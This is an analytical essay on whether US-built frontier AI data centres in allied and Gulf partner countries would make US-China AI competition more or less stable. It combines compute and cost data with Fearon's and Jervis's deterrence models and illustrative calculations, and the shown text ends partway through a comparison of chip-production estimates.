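# Would US-built data centres in allied countries stabilise or destabilise great-power AI competition?

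## The question and the facts behind it

Companies train and run the most advanced AI models in frontier data centres, which can hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of the world's frontier capacity is in the United States, but American firms also build in other countries. Few people have studied whether this makes the rivalry between the United States and China safer or more dangerous. One user of a discussion forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, listed the question among AI research projects that he thought had seen little work. He asked whether geopolitics would become more or less stable if the United States co-built secure data centres in allied countries.

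When another user answered that it would probably destabilise, he gave three reasons for thinking the opposite:

- Sites abroad would give countries other than the United States more leverage, which makes deals that share the benefits of AI more likely.
- The United States would find it harder to go back on promises to develop models safely and not misuse them if its allies could easily spy on the sites, or if it had agreed to let others monitor them.
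- The sites would keep the Western democracies ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

The objector, who works in the data-centre industry of an American ally, thought that in return for these benefits hosts would give up sovereignty over the site and oversight by their own regulators, and that a conspicuous American presence in a large city would cause a national political fight. (The comparison was with Pine Gap, the joint US-Australian signals base near Alice Springs.) The objector also doubted that Washington would want to build sites its allies could spy on when it has so much computing power close to its own capital, and asked what "stability" meant.

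Most of this disagreement is about relations between the United States and its allies. The questioner expected host countries to gain leverage over Washington and a way to hold it to its promises, while the objector expected them to give up control of the site. Only the claim about keeping the democracies ahead concerns China directly, and the objector did not answer it. The question also assumes that the sites are co-built, secure and in allied countries, but some of the largest overseas projects now planned are in Gulf states that have no mutual defence treaty with the United States and are therefore partners, not allies. Evidence about one group does not automatically apply to the other.

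### What the sites contain

xAI's Colossus in Tennessee was the most powerful known AI supercomputer in March 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put it at 200,000 AI chips, about $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts (MW) of power, as much as 250,000 households use. They also found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months since 2019, so a record of this kind does not last long.

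A data centre needs networking gear, cooling systems, transformers and generators as well as chips, but most of the money goes into the computing equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites one estimate that IT equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the upfront cost, and its own financial model uses a share of around 70 per cent. That equipment costs roughly the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour does little to attract a builder.

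A site also holds assets that money cannot quickly replace. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists proprietary software, training data and model weights alongside the chips. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Companies use the chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a great many chips work together on a large body of data to produce a model, which is a set of weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer a query or do a task. Users wait for the answers to their queries, and distance adds delay, so companies prefer to put inference near the people it serves. Training runs don't keep users waiting like this, so Brookings treats training as far less dependent on location. Companies also put inference abroad because some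 countries require them to process certain data on their territory (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*).

An American company with customers in Europe or Asia will therefore want some chips there regardless of US-China relations, but it has more freedom in choosing where to train its models. The distinction is imperfect, since developers also run a lot of inference for their own research. Analysts disagree about whether training or inference is growing faster. The International Energy Agency says that AI's energy use has shifted decisively towards inference, while a 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear.

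### Builder, operator, host and user

An "American data centre" involves four roles, and different countries can fill them. The builder constructs and equips the site. The operator runs it day to day and controls access to the machines. The host state has legal authority over the site. The user runs work on the chips, often from another continent.

Stargate UAE, a planned cluster of one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) in Abu Dhabi, spreads these roles across at least three countries. The United Arab Emirates is the host, the Emirati technology company G42 is the builder, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. The American companies Nvidia and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners. The cluster is to form part of a five-gigawatt campus expected to cost more than $30 billion, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres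 could be an opportunity* (2026). OpenAI's customers, who could be almost anywhere, will presumably be among the users.

In a smaller project that reverses the arrangement, an Abu Dhabi company plans to install American chips in neutral Switzerland. Aleria, which helps governments and businesses run AI within their own infrastructure, announced in October 2026 that it would deploy 3,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips there with the American data-storage company DDN. Because the project involves three countries, it is not obvious which government an outsider should ask about what the chips are running.

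Much of the argument about overseas sites depends on which role a writer has in mind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host country does not automatically control the models that a foreign company trains in its territory, and that any model running there will fall behind without updates from the provider. Pilz and colleagues similarly warn that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners sell access over the internet.

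### Where the compute is

That warning applies to the best-known figures on the distribution of compute, the computing power that AI needs. As of May 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give China 14 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, which once led scientific supercomputing, have only marginal shares. These figures are rough because the dataset that Pilz and colleagues assembled, which yields the same shares, covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, though they think its distribution is broadly representative.

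Newer numbers point the same way. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports Epoch AI estimates drawn from customs records and chip-production data. On these, the United States received about 72 per cent of the new AI computing power that suppliers delivered between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 per cent. China's share by number of chips was higher, at 18 per cent, but its chips were weaker. The American share has also been rising:

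| Period | US share of new AI computing power |
|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | 60–63% a year |
| 2025 | about 72% |
| First half of 2026 | about 78% |

The newsletter is a second-hand source, and its figures count new supply, while the 2025 figures count machines already running. I would not expect the two sets of figures to differ much, though.

The two measures should stay close because most existing compute was supplied recently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of world AI compute at 3.3 times a year since 2022, and at that pace about 70 per cent of the total is less than a year old. In mid-2026, compute was still concentrating in the United States, despite companies' announced plans abroad.

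Compute can also be counted by owner. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If one of them moved a site from Texas to Finland, the American share would fall by location but not by ownership.

### Why companies build abroad

Companies build some data centres overseas to serve customers there or comply with data laws, and others to secure funding. AI developers need capital, and Gulf sovereign wealth funds have invested in AI infrastructure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that speed matters most to a company that simply wants a large cluster. They model the same hypothetical 100 MW site in ten countries over a twelve-year life, counting construction, chips, power, taxes and revenue. They estimate that the site would be worth roughly $10 billion in the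 United States, and that a one-year delay would reduce that by about $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by $441 million, losing the usual state tax incentives by $338 million, and a moderate tariff on servers by $172 million.

At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month, but a whole year's delay loses only $543 million because most of the revenue is postponed, and the loss reflects the lower value of money received later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that committed capital sits idle in the meantime, and that a company developing its own models also falls behind in research.

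Countries, then, differ mainly in time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. Estimates are about 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first, while an American project has to deal with several utilities, grid operators, regulators, landowners and local governments.

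On these numbers, an American company has little reason to build abroad. The Emirati site is worth only about 3.5 per cent more than the American one, and that estimate excludes the war with Iran, which brought drone strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026. In the model, even a short war makes the Emirati site worth 1.7 per cent less than the American one. Several allies, including South Korea and Germany, are much slower than either country, which makes them poor choices for a company that cares about speed.

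One extra year of delay in the United States would drop it from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. Finland and Canada are treaty allies, so American delay could send some sites to the kind of country the forum question is about. The model rests on public data and many debatable assumptions, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on any single figure. The 24-month estimate counts only from the point when a project has its major permits and a confirmed power supply, so it leaves out the stage at which local opposition has most of its effect. It also assumes a favourable jurisdiction, such as Texas.

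### Opposition inside the United States

Getting electricity for American data centres was already difficult before politics became an obstacle. In 2023, a new power source took five years on average to connect to the American grid, up from less than two years in the early 2000s. A new data centre in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a connection. Many companies now install gas turbines on site to supply power while they wait. This works for hundreds of megawatts but gets difficult for gigawatts.

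Public opposition has since hardened. Sunnucks, in *Blue blowout*, cites a tally of 372 data-centre moratoriums and another 43 permanent bans nationwide, and New York has a statewide moratorium. In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. Those five states hold 37 per cent of planned American data-centre capacity, and Texas alone holds 22.8 per cent, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Texas's incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on construction, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio have pledged pauses on large sites. Voters favoured limits in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures on data centres decided in 2026, according to Bragg.

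Texas is both the Carnegie model's example of a favourable place to build and the largest state whose next governor wants to stop building. It is hard to say how much the governors' pledges will slow construction. They are not yet law, and the new governors do not take office until January 2027. Governors appoint utility regulators and influence tax incentives, but local authorities keep important planning powers. Despite the opposition, capacity under construction in the United States rose by 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026. Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that the Senate has also passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. The bill now goes to the House.

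Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay up to 45 per cent of planned American data centres. Companies are already hedging by looking abroad. Google's parent, Alphabet, announced a $15 billion data-centre plan in Malaysia the day after the elections, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it was looking at sites worldwide to "reduce concentration risks". One consultant Sunnucks interviewed expects companies to try friendlier US states, federal land and sites with their own power before they send work overseas. That seems plausible because, in the model, companies gain little by leaving unless the delays at home are long.

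### What stands abroad in late 2026

Announcements run well ahead of working machines, and the gap is wide in allies and partner states alike. Among the allies:

- Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI site in operation in mid-2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.
- Every major publicly reported AI data centre in Europe, taken together, appears to hold less computing power than the one cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.
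- Australia and France have plans on the scale of a gigawatt, though local or third-country firms may take some of the roles in them.
- Finland has at least one proposed American site.

Among the partner states:

- The UAE has real capacity. Abu Dhabi has 374 MW, and the operator Khazna runs 673 MW across 30 data centres, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi data centre leaders unite to meet soaring AI demand* (2026). These totals cover data centres of all kinds, and most of that capacity need not be American-built or suited to frontier AI. Stargate UAE and its five-gigawatt campus are still plans.
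- In Saudi Arabia the state-owned company Humain plans an 84 MW project with Nvidia and is aiming for more than 6 GW by 2034.
- Bahrain hosts an Amazon cloud site.
- Malaysia has Google's announcement.

*Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026), from the Middle East business publication MEED, described the Gulf pipeline in October as "still almost entirely at the design stage". There is therefore very little to observe about US-built data centres in allied countries, and even the Gulf offers more evidence about negotiations than about operating frontier sites.

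The plans now face a threat from Washington too. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad or put a "tremendous tax" on those that did, because otherwise China would "take all of them". Eighteen months earlier he had announced the agreements to build in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The threat may never take effect, since Congress holds the power to tax and Trump said he had not yet told his officials about the idea. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) nonetheless counts it as a new risk to a regional pipeline worth $153 billion. Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the project Trump singled out was a proposed site in Finland, a NATO member since 2023, rather than one in the Gulf.

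## What would count as stability

The objector in the forum exchange did not know what criteria people were using to judge stability. Nuclear strategists, who have used the word since the Cold War, have never agreed on a definition either. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports that Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in talks on the New START nuclear treaty, found three meanings in use:

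- In the narrowest, no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force.
- In a broader one, there is no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states.
- In the broadest, states in a region or across the world enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

Stability is best defined narrowly when assessing data centres. A few sites could change how much the United States or China gains by striking first or building faster, and whether each has reason to believe the other's promises, but they will not determine whether the two countries live in harmony. These three possible effects need separate tests.

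### Three tests

Crisis stability is a condition in which no rival gains by attacking or sabotaging first in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory in 1960. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's, the side that strikes first has an advantage, so each has reason to strike before the other does, even if neither wants a war. Similarly, if a country's armed forces come to depend on the models a data centre runs, a rival could gain a lot by disabling it in the opening hours of a war. The data centre's owner knows this too, and so has its own reason to move first.

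*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows when a first-strike advantage is large enough to rule out peace. Let p_f be state A's chance of winning if it attacks first, p_s its chance if it strikes second, and c_A and c_B the two sides' costs of war as a share of the value of what they dispute. If p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B, no peaceful settlement can hold, because at least one side would always do better by attacking. For example, if the costs add up to 0.3, the condition holds for a state that wins 70 per cent of the time when it attacks first and 30 per cent when it strikes second, a difference of 0.4. Fearon doubted that real states often reach this point. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle, since it leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep.

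Arms-race stability means that one side's build-up does not push the other to speed up or cut back on safety. The nuclear definition has no close parallel to the part about safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what developers lose by racing: caution, time for research on making AI systems pursue the intended goals, and the chance to notice signs of danger. China could therefore respond to a new American cluster by testing its models less before using them, even if it bought no new chips.

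Many scholars would object to the term "arms race". According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though the competition could include a race in military applications. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that arms races do not reliably cause war, but that within an existing rivalry, such as the one between the United States and China, they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. The test still applies because it concerns only how one side reacts to the other. If China would have built the same data centres anyway to serve its own companies, the American site has not made the race worse.

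Acton treats crisis and arms-race instability as results of the same fear, which states act on over different timescales. A state that fears a nuclear attack can fire its weapons within minutes, put them on alert within days, move them within months or build more over several years. In early 1962, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had studied a first-strike plan the previous summer, and this partly led him to send missiles to Cuba. With AI, an arms race can more easily occur without crisis instability, because a state may race out of fear of falling behind economically even if it never expects anyone to attack its data centres.

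The third test is whether states can make credible commitments about AI, promises that others have reason to believe because breaking them would be detected or would harm the state that broke them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building such guarantees into chips, distinguishes two promises states might want from each other. One is that AI development will not significantly change the balance of power. The other allows that the balance may change but rules out threats to other states' sovereignty, especially to their nuclear deterrents. Washington would probably find the second promise easier to make, since it could keep its lead.

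### The security dilemma

A country can fail the arms-race test without any hostile intent. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as the problem that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. People can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbours, but it is much harder for states to protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough to do so could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, even if Britain meant them no harm.

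Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage. AI chips are hard to classify as defensive or offensive because the same cluster can switch within a day from running a customer-service model to looking for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. Jervis split the question of advantage into two parts. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether a state does better to attack or to wait, given the forces it already has, which affects stability in the short run.

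Whether a build-up stops growing can depend on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. Suppose each side needs 50 cents to offset every extra dollar the other spends. If one side spends an extra $100 billion, the other responds with $50 billion, the first responds with $25 billion, and the build-up dies out. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.50, the responses are $150 billion, then $225 billion, and the race accelerates until someone runs out of money. These figures are invented, and the real ratio for AI is hard to know.

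Jervis also described how states often try to control land or resources outside their borders for protection, and then feel they must protect those as well. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere to guard because it was supposed to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. An American data centre abroad could have a similar effect if Washington came to think it also had to defend the power stations and undersea cables the site relied on.

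### The commitment problem

War is costly, so there should always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. The second reason, known as the commitment problem, can cause a war even between states that understand each other perfectly, whereas misunderstanding plays a large part in many accounts of the security dilemma.

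His model of preventive war has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B. In each period A demands a share of the disputed issues, which are worth 1 in total, and B either accepts or fights. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in all later ones. B's cost of war is c_B. Both states value a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

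From the second period on, A will use its new strength to demand as much as B will accept without fighting. B knows this in advance. The most that A can do to compensate B is to give it everything in the first period. B attacks if even that is not enough, which happens when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Take δ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.6. If A's chance of winning will rise only to 0.65, the left side is 0.585 − 0.6 = −0.015, so B does not attack even if war costs it nothing. If A's chance will rise to 0.8, the left side is 0.12. Even if war costs B as much as the whole disputed prize for one period (c_B = 1), the right side is only 0.01, so B attacks. A large, sudden shift in power is therefore more dangerous than a small one.

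B attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect A ever to invade. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and so endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but no one could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger. Fearon thought this fear made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, but he did not think it produced the war by itself.

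The United States has most of the world's compute, so in AI it is probably A and China is probably B. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's model to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its author thinks that a country developing superintelligence alone would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no one could constrain the country. Rivals would have little reason to trust promises it made beforehand, because no one could then punish it for breaking them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more optimistic about whether the United States could make such promises believable. It finds that this would be very hard if rivals are confident that the United States will gain this advantage and use it against them, but considerably easier if they are unsure. The promises would then only have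 to keep a rival's worry below the level at which it would start a war.

Fearon quotes A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, while Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, call preventive war historically rare. Both can be right, because power shifts all the time but great powers seldom fight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that AI would cause such a war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. However, it also points out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A worried state also has milder options than war. Negele and colleagues mention export controls, cyberattacks on data centres, racing harder and diplomacy.

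In Fearon's model, a rising state can also have an incentive to limit its new strength or transfer part of it, because this may save it from attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason. Putting American chips where another government could switch them off might look like a similar limit. But it would reassure China only if China believed that the host would use the switch against Washington, and China would have reason to doubt this of a close military ally.

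### A simplified illustration

The effect of hosting is easier to follow in a cruder model than Fearon's, one with no bargaining and no discounting. The numbers are invented. Suppose a rival attacks now if

(p1 − p2) × V > c

Here p1 is the rival's chance of prevailing if it acts now, p2 is its chance if it waits, V is the value of what is at stake and c is the cost of attacking. These are the declining state's probabilities, whereas Fearon uses the rising state's, so a rise in A's chances from 0.6 to 0.8 in his model is a fall in the rival's chances from 0.4 to 0.2 in this one.

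If V is 100, the rival loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 by waiting. It attacks if c is 15 and holds back if c is 25. The table shows what happens when the other terms change.

| Case | p1 | p2 | V | c | (p1 − p2) × V | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost of attack | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 20 | Yes |
| High cost of attack | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100 | 25 | 20 | No |
| High cost, larger American lead | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 25 | 30 | Yes |
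| High cost, exposed site | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 25 | 30 | Yes |
| Larger lead and an ally's defence commitment | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 35 | 30 | No |
| Low cost, shared benefits | 0.4 | 0.2 | 70 | 15 | 14 | No |

Allied hosting can change every term. If it lets American companies build more than they otherwise would, the American lead grows and p2 falls. If the site is easy to attack, the rival can achieve more by acting now, so p1 rises. A mutual defence treaty raises c, because an attack on the site is also an attack on the ally. If hosting leads to deals that share the benefits of AI, losing hurts the rival less and V falls. This works only if China shares in the benefits or at least trusts the promises that come with them.

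These effects can also occur together. A large, exposed site that extends the American lead might raise p1 to 0.5 and cut p2 to 0.1, which brings the rival's loss from waiting to 40. To prevent an attack, the alliance commitment would then have to raise c, the rival's expected loss from attacking, above 40. A partner state such as the UAE has no treaty commitment, so c depends on whether the rival expects Washington to retaliate anyway. c is also lower for an untraceable cyberattack than for a missile strike, so a site may be safe from missiles but still vulnerable to cyberattack.

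### Peace, dominance and equality

Whether a situation is stable by these three tests is a separate question from whether it is peaceful. Europe's great powers were at peace before July 1914, even though they already had the military technology, and many of the beliefs about the value of striking first, that made the crisis so dangerous. States can also go to war over a political quarrel when neither gains by attacking first. Critics have long complained that stability theory ignores the politics behind wars. Acton replies that the theory was only ever meant to cover one route to war, in which a state strikes because it fears the other side will. In a stable situation, no one should feel forced to do that, even if relations break down for some other reason.

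American dominance is different from stability. Jervis warned that when a state makes itself safe by becoming more powerful than most others, the problem remains, because its safety gives it a base from which to exploit them. More vulnerable states grow apprehensive and arm. A large enough American lead might eventually leave China unable to resist, but Fearon's model predicts that the temptation to attack is strongest as that point approaches. Americans have not always kept the two aims separate. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a reassessment of Schelling's work, points out that he advocated both nuclear stability and coercion, and that the United States pursued both. Someone who values an American lead for its own sake can still favour allied data centres, but that is a separate argument from the claim that they stabilise competition.

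Stability also does not require equal power. Jervis argued that if defence is much stronger than attack, a state can feel secure with forces far smaller than its rival's. Relations between two equal states can be very unstable if each could disarm the other in a single strike. Chinese writers may not accept this, however. Acton found that many regard balance and symmetry as essential to strategic stability, and doubt that the classic concept applies directly to relations with a stronger United States. Because the United States leads in compute, a Chinese official could reject an arrangement as unstable even if it passed all three tests.

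### Two invented sites

Suppose the United States builds its next big cluster on the coast of an Asian ally, agrees with China to cap the site's size, and lets Chinese inspectors count the chips. The site does well on arms-race stability because China can see how much capacity it faces and has less reason to hurry. It also does well on commitment because cheating would be hard to hide. But the cluster holds a third of America's frontier capacity, depends on one power line and sits within range of Chinese missiles. In a crisis over Taiwan, China could destroy all that capacity in an hour, and the inspectors' reports would help it target the site.

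A data centre could pass the crisis test but fail the other two. Suppose one is built inside a mountain in northern Europe, with its own power supply and copies of every important model elsewhere. An attack would achieve little, so neither side has much reason to hurry in a crisis. But the site also doubles American training capacity, and Washington refuses to discuss what it runs. China assumes the worst, invests heavily in its own clusters and spends less time testing models.

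*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) similarly found that merely cutting the number of American and Soviet nuclear weapons would do little for stability and might even reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the total. In the same way, the coastal site is still a tempting target even though it has a cap.

Inspectors at the mountain site might fix some of its problems. The LessWrong essay argues that shared knowledge of each side's AI capabilities probably reduces the chance of war, but that a state might also learn something that alarms it more. Inspections will calm the race if they show that the mountain holds fewer chips than China feared, but not if they show that it holds more. Mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, also depends on rivals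 being able to see each other's progress.

### Compared with what?

A site can only be stabilising in comparison with something else. Jervis gives an example of a badly chosen comparison. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared three possibilities: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. It concluded that Britain should build, since matching Russia would leave Britain no better off but letting Russia build alone would leave it much worse off. The memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

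President Trump's warning that China would take overseas sites has a similar gap. It leaves out the possibility that the sites stay in the hands of the Americans or their allies. Supporters of allied hosting can make the opposite mistake, by comparing an American site in Finland only with a Chinese one. At least four other comparisons are possible, and each changes different terms in the illustration:

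- If the same site would otherwise stand in Texas, moving it to Finland hardly changes the American lead. What changes is how easily a rival can hit it and what an attack would cost. A NATO treaty raises that cost, but probably not as high as the cost of attacking American soil.
- If no one would otherwise build the site, it adds to the American lead and also gives a rival something new to attack.
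- If the company would otherwise build in the UAE, the Finnish site brings a defence treaty that the Emirati one lacks.
- If the ally would otherwise build and own the site itself, the main difference is who controls the chips and whose promises China has to believe.

The answer also depends on what the data centre does. Brookings frames the policy choice as deciding which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. A Finnish data centre that only answers customers' queries may barely affect China's chances of catching up, while one that trains the most advanced American models could affect them a great deal.

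## Keeping democracies ahead

One of the forum questioner's reasons for expecting stability was that sites in allied countries would keep the Western democracies ahead of China. That argument works only if four claims are true:

- The United States cannot build enough data centres at home in time.
- Sites in allied countries add computing capacity and do not simply move it out of the United States.
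- The extra capacity gives the democracies a lasting lead over China.
- A larger lead makes the competition safer.

The first two depend on whether American companies are short of places to plug in their chips or short of the chips themselves.

### Power or chips

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the fullest case that America is short of places to build data centres. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will probably use more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. If the United States keeps its share of about three-quarters, it will need 75 GW. That is 6 per cent of current American generating capacity, but by one estimate the country added the equivalent of only 50 GW of round-the-clock capacity between 2000 and 2023. Growth has since picked up. The Star's *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained* (2026) cites an official projection of 64 GW of new capacity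 in 2025 alone, though this counts solar panels at their full midday output.

The equipment is scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. In *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for American manufacturers, puts the wait for a large transformer at up to five years. It also finds that shortages of equipment and power are delaying about 40 per cent of planned American capacity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that his company's biggest problem is power rather than a glut of chips. In *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington likewise calls physical infrastructure the "binding constraint" on AI.

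Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, gives more weight to chips. His 2026 report *Voltcraft* estimates how much compute American and Chinese companies will make and where customers will install it. He told Faster, Please!, a newsletter and podcast, that advanced chips are still in a seller's market, and that for at least three years Washington will face difficult choices about who gets them. If every chip has a buyer with a powered building waiting for it, the chips installed at a new site in Japan would otherwise have gone somewhere else.

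The record up to mid-2026 fits Fedasiuk's view better. The American share of new compute was still rising, which is hard to explain if companies were already running out of places to build at home. But the claim that America can't build enough in time is about the next few years, and the politics have changed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June that the broadest efforts to block construction were unlikely to succeed. Five months later, Texas elected a governor who has promised a moratorium. The claim is therefore plausible for the late 2020s, but nobody has shown that it is true today.

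### When an allied site adds capacity

The amount of compute American companies can run is limited by their supply of chips or their total supply of power, whichever is smaller. Suppose they can buy 100 units of chips but have power at home for only 80. The other 20 would sit idle unless allied sites had enough power to run them. If the companies have power at home for all 100, allied sites add no compute, because every chip sent there would otherwise have run in the United States.

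| Chips | Power at home | Power at allied sites | Running without allies | Running with allies | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |

How much computing capacity a site adds depends on American power and chip production when it opens, not when a government approves it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a British site would take 34 months from approval to running its first chips, so one approved in January 2027 would start in November 2029. If American power supply has caught up with chip production by then, the British site will only displace American capacity. If chip production has grown faster than American power supply, the site will add more capacity than expected.

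Allied sites may also compete with American ones for the same turbines and transformers. If transformers are the bottleneck, a site in Finland could delay one in Ohio even if there are enough chips for both. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have in mind places with energy to offer, such as Canada (hydropower), northern Europe (wind) and Australia (solar). They calculate that the United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, and well over what China generates. However, homes and factories already use most of that electricity. Germany has one of Europe's largest grids but the slowest timetable of the ten countries in their model. A better measure would be the spare power that a site could connect to by a given date, but they do not provide that figure.

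Data centres drawing 100 GW all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, more than the six Gulf monarchies together generated in 2023 (just over 800). The Gulf states can host some very large sites, but they can't replace a wider network.

Allies might also help by increasing the supply of chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that no single Western market can match China's protected home market and huge production capacity together, so the West has to pool its demand and its factories. A bigger guaranteed market would justify more chip plants, and the 100 units in the example would become 120. This is a good argument for a coalition but a weaker one for building data centres in allied countries, since a customer in Seoul creates demand for chips even if the chips are in Texas.

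Some supporters of overseas data centres accept that these sites will displace American ones. Fedasiuk suggests Washington might want to serve Singapore before "certain constituencies in Des Moines", because he expects Chinese chips to become a workable alternative there by about 2028 or 2029. The agreement with the UAE, which Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, puts at 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, follows similar reasoning. Demand exceeds supply, so those chips would have found other buyers. The agreement is meant to win a customer before China does, which it can do even if total capacity stays the same. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also say they want to shift relative progress towards democracies, not to speed up construction overall.

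Winning customers is different from having the most capable AI, though. Fedasiuk would like American companies to run the overseas sites and reserve at least part of their capacity for American work. Otherwise, a site built abroad instead of in the US might leave American developers with less compute than before. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a data centre's location hardly matters outside high-frequency trading, because whoever pays most can rent the compute from anywhere. That may hold in normal times, but it assumes that the host's government and the rival's will both keep letting the highest bidder rent it.

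### How long a lead would last

Every estimate gives the United States a large advantage in making chips, but they disagree about which way it is moving:

- Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 per cent of America's in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026.
- Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares the leading company in each country. It estimates that Huawei produced about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, and expects 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.
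- Fedasiuk told Faster, Please! that the American system makes about 20 times as much compute as China's, and that this could fall to 8 times by 2028, when China might meet a third of its own demand.

The council expects the gap to more than double in two years, while Fedasiuk expects it to shrink by more than half. They are measuring slightly different things, and Fedasiuk warns that the answer depends on whether one counts chips, the power they draw or the calculations they can do.

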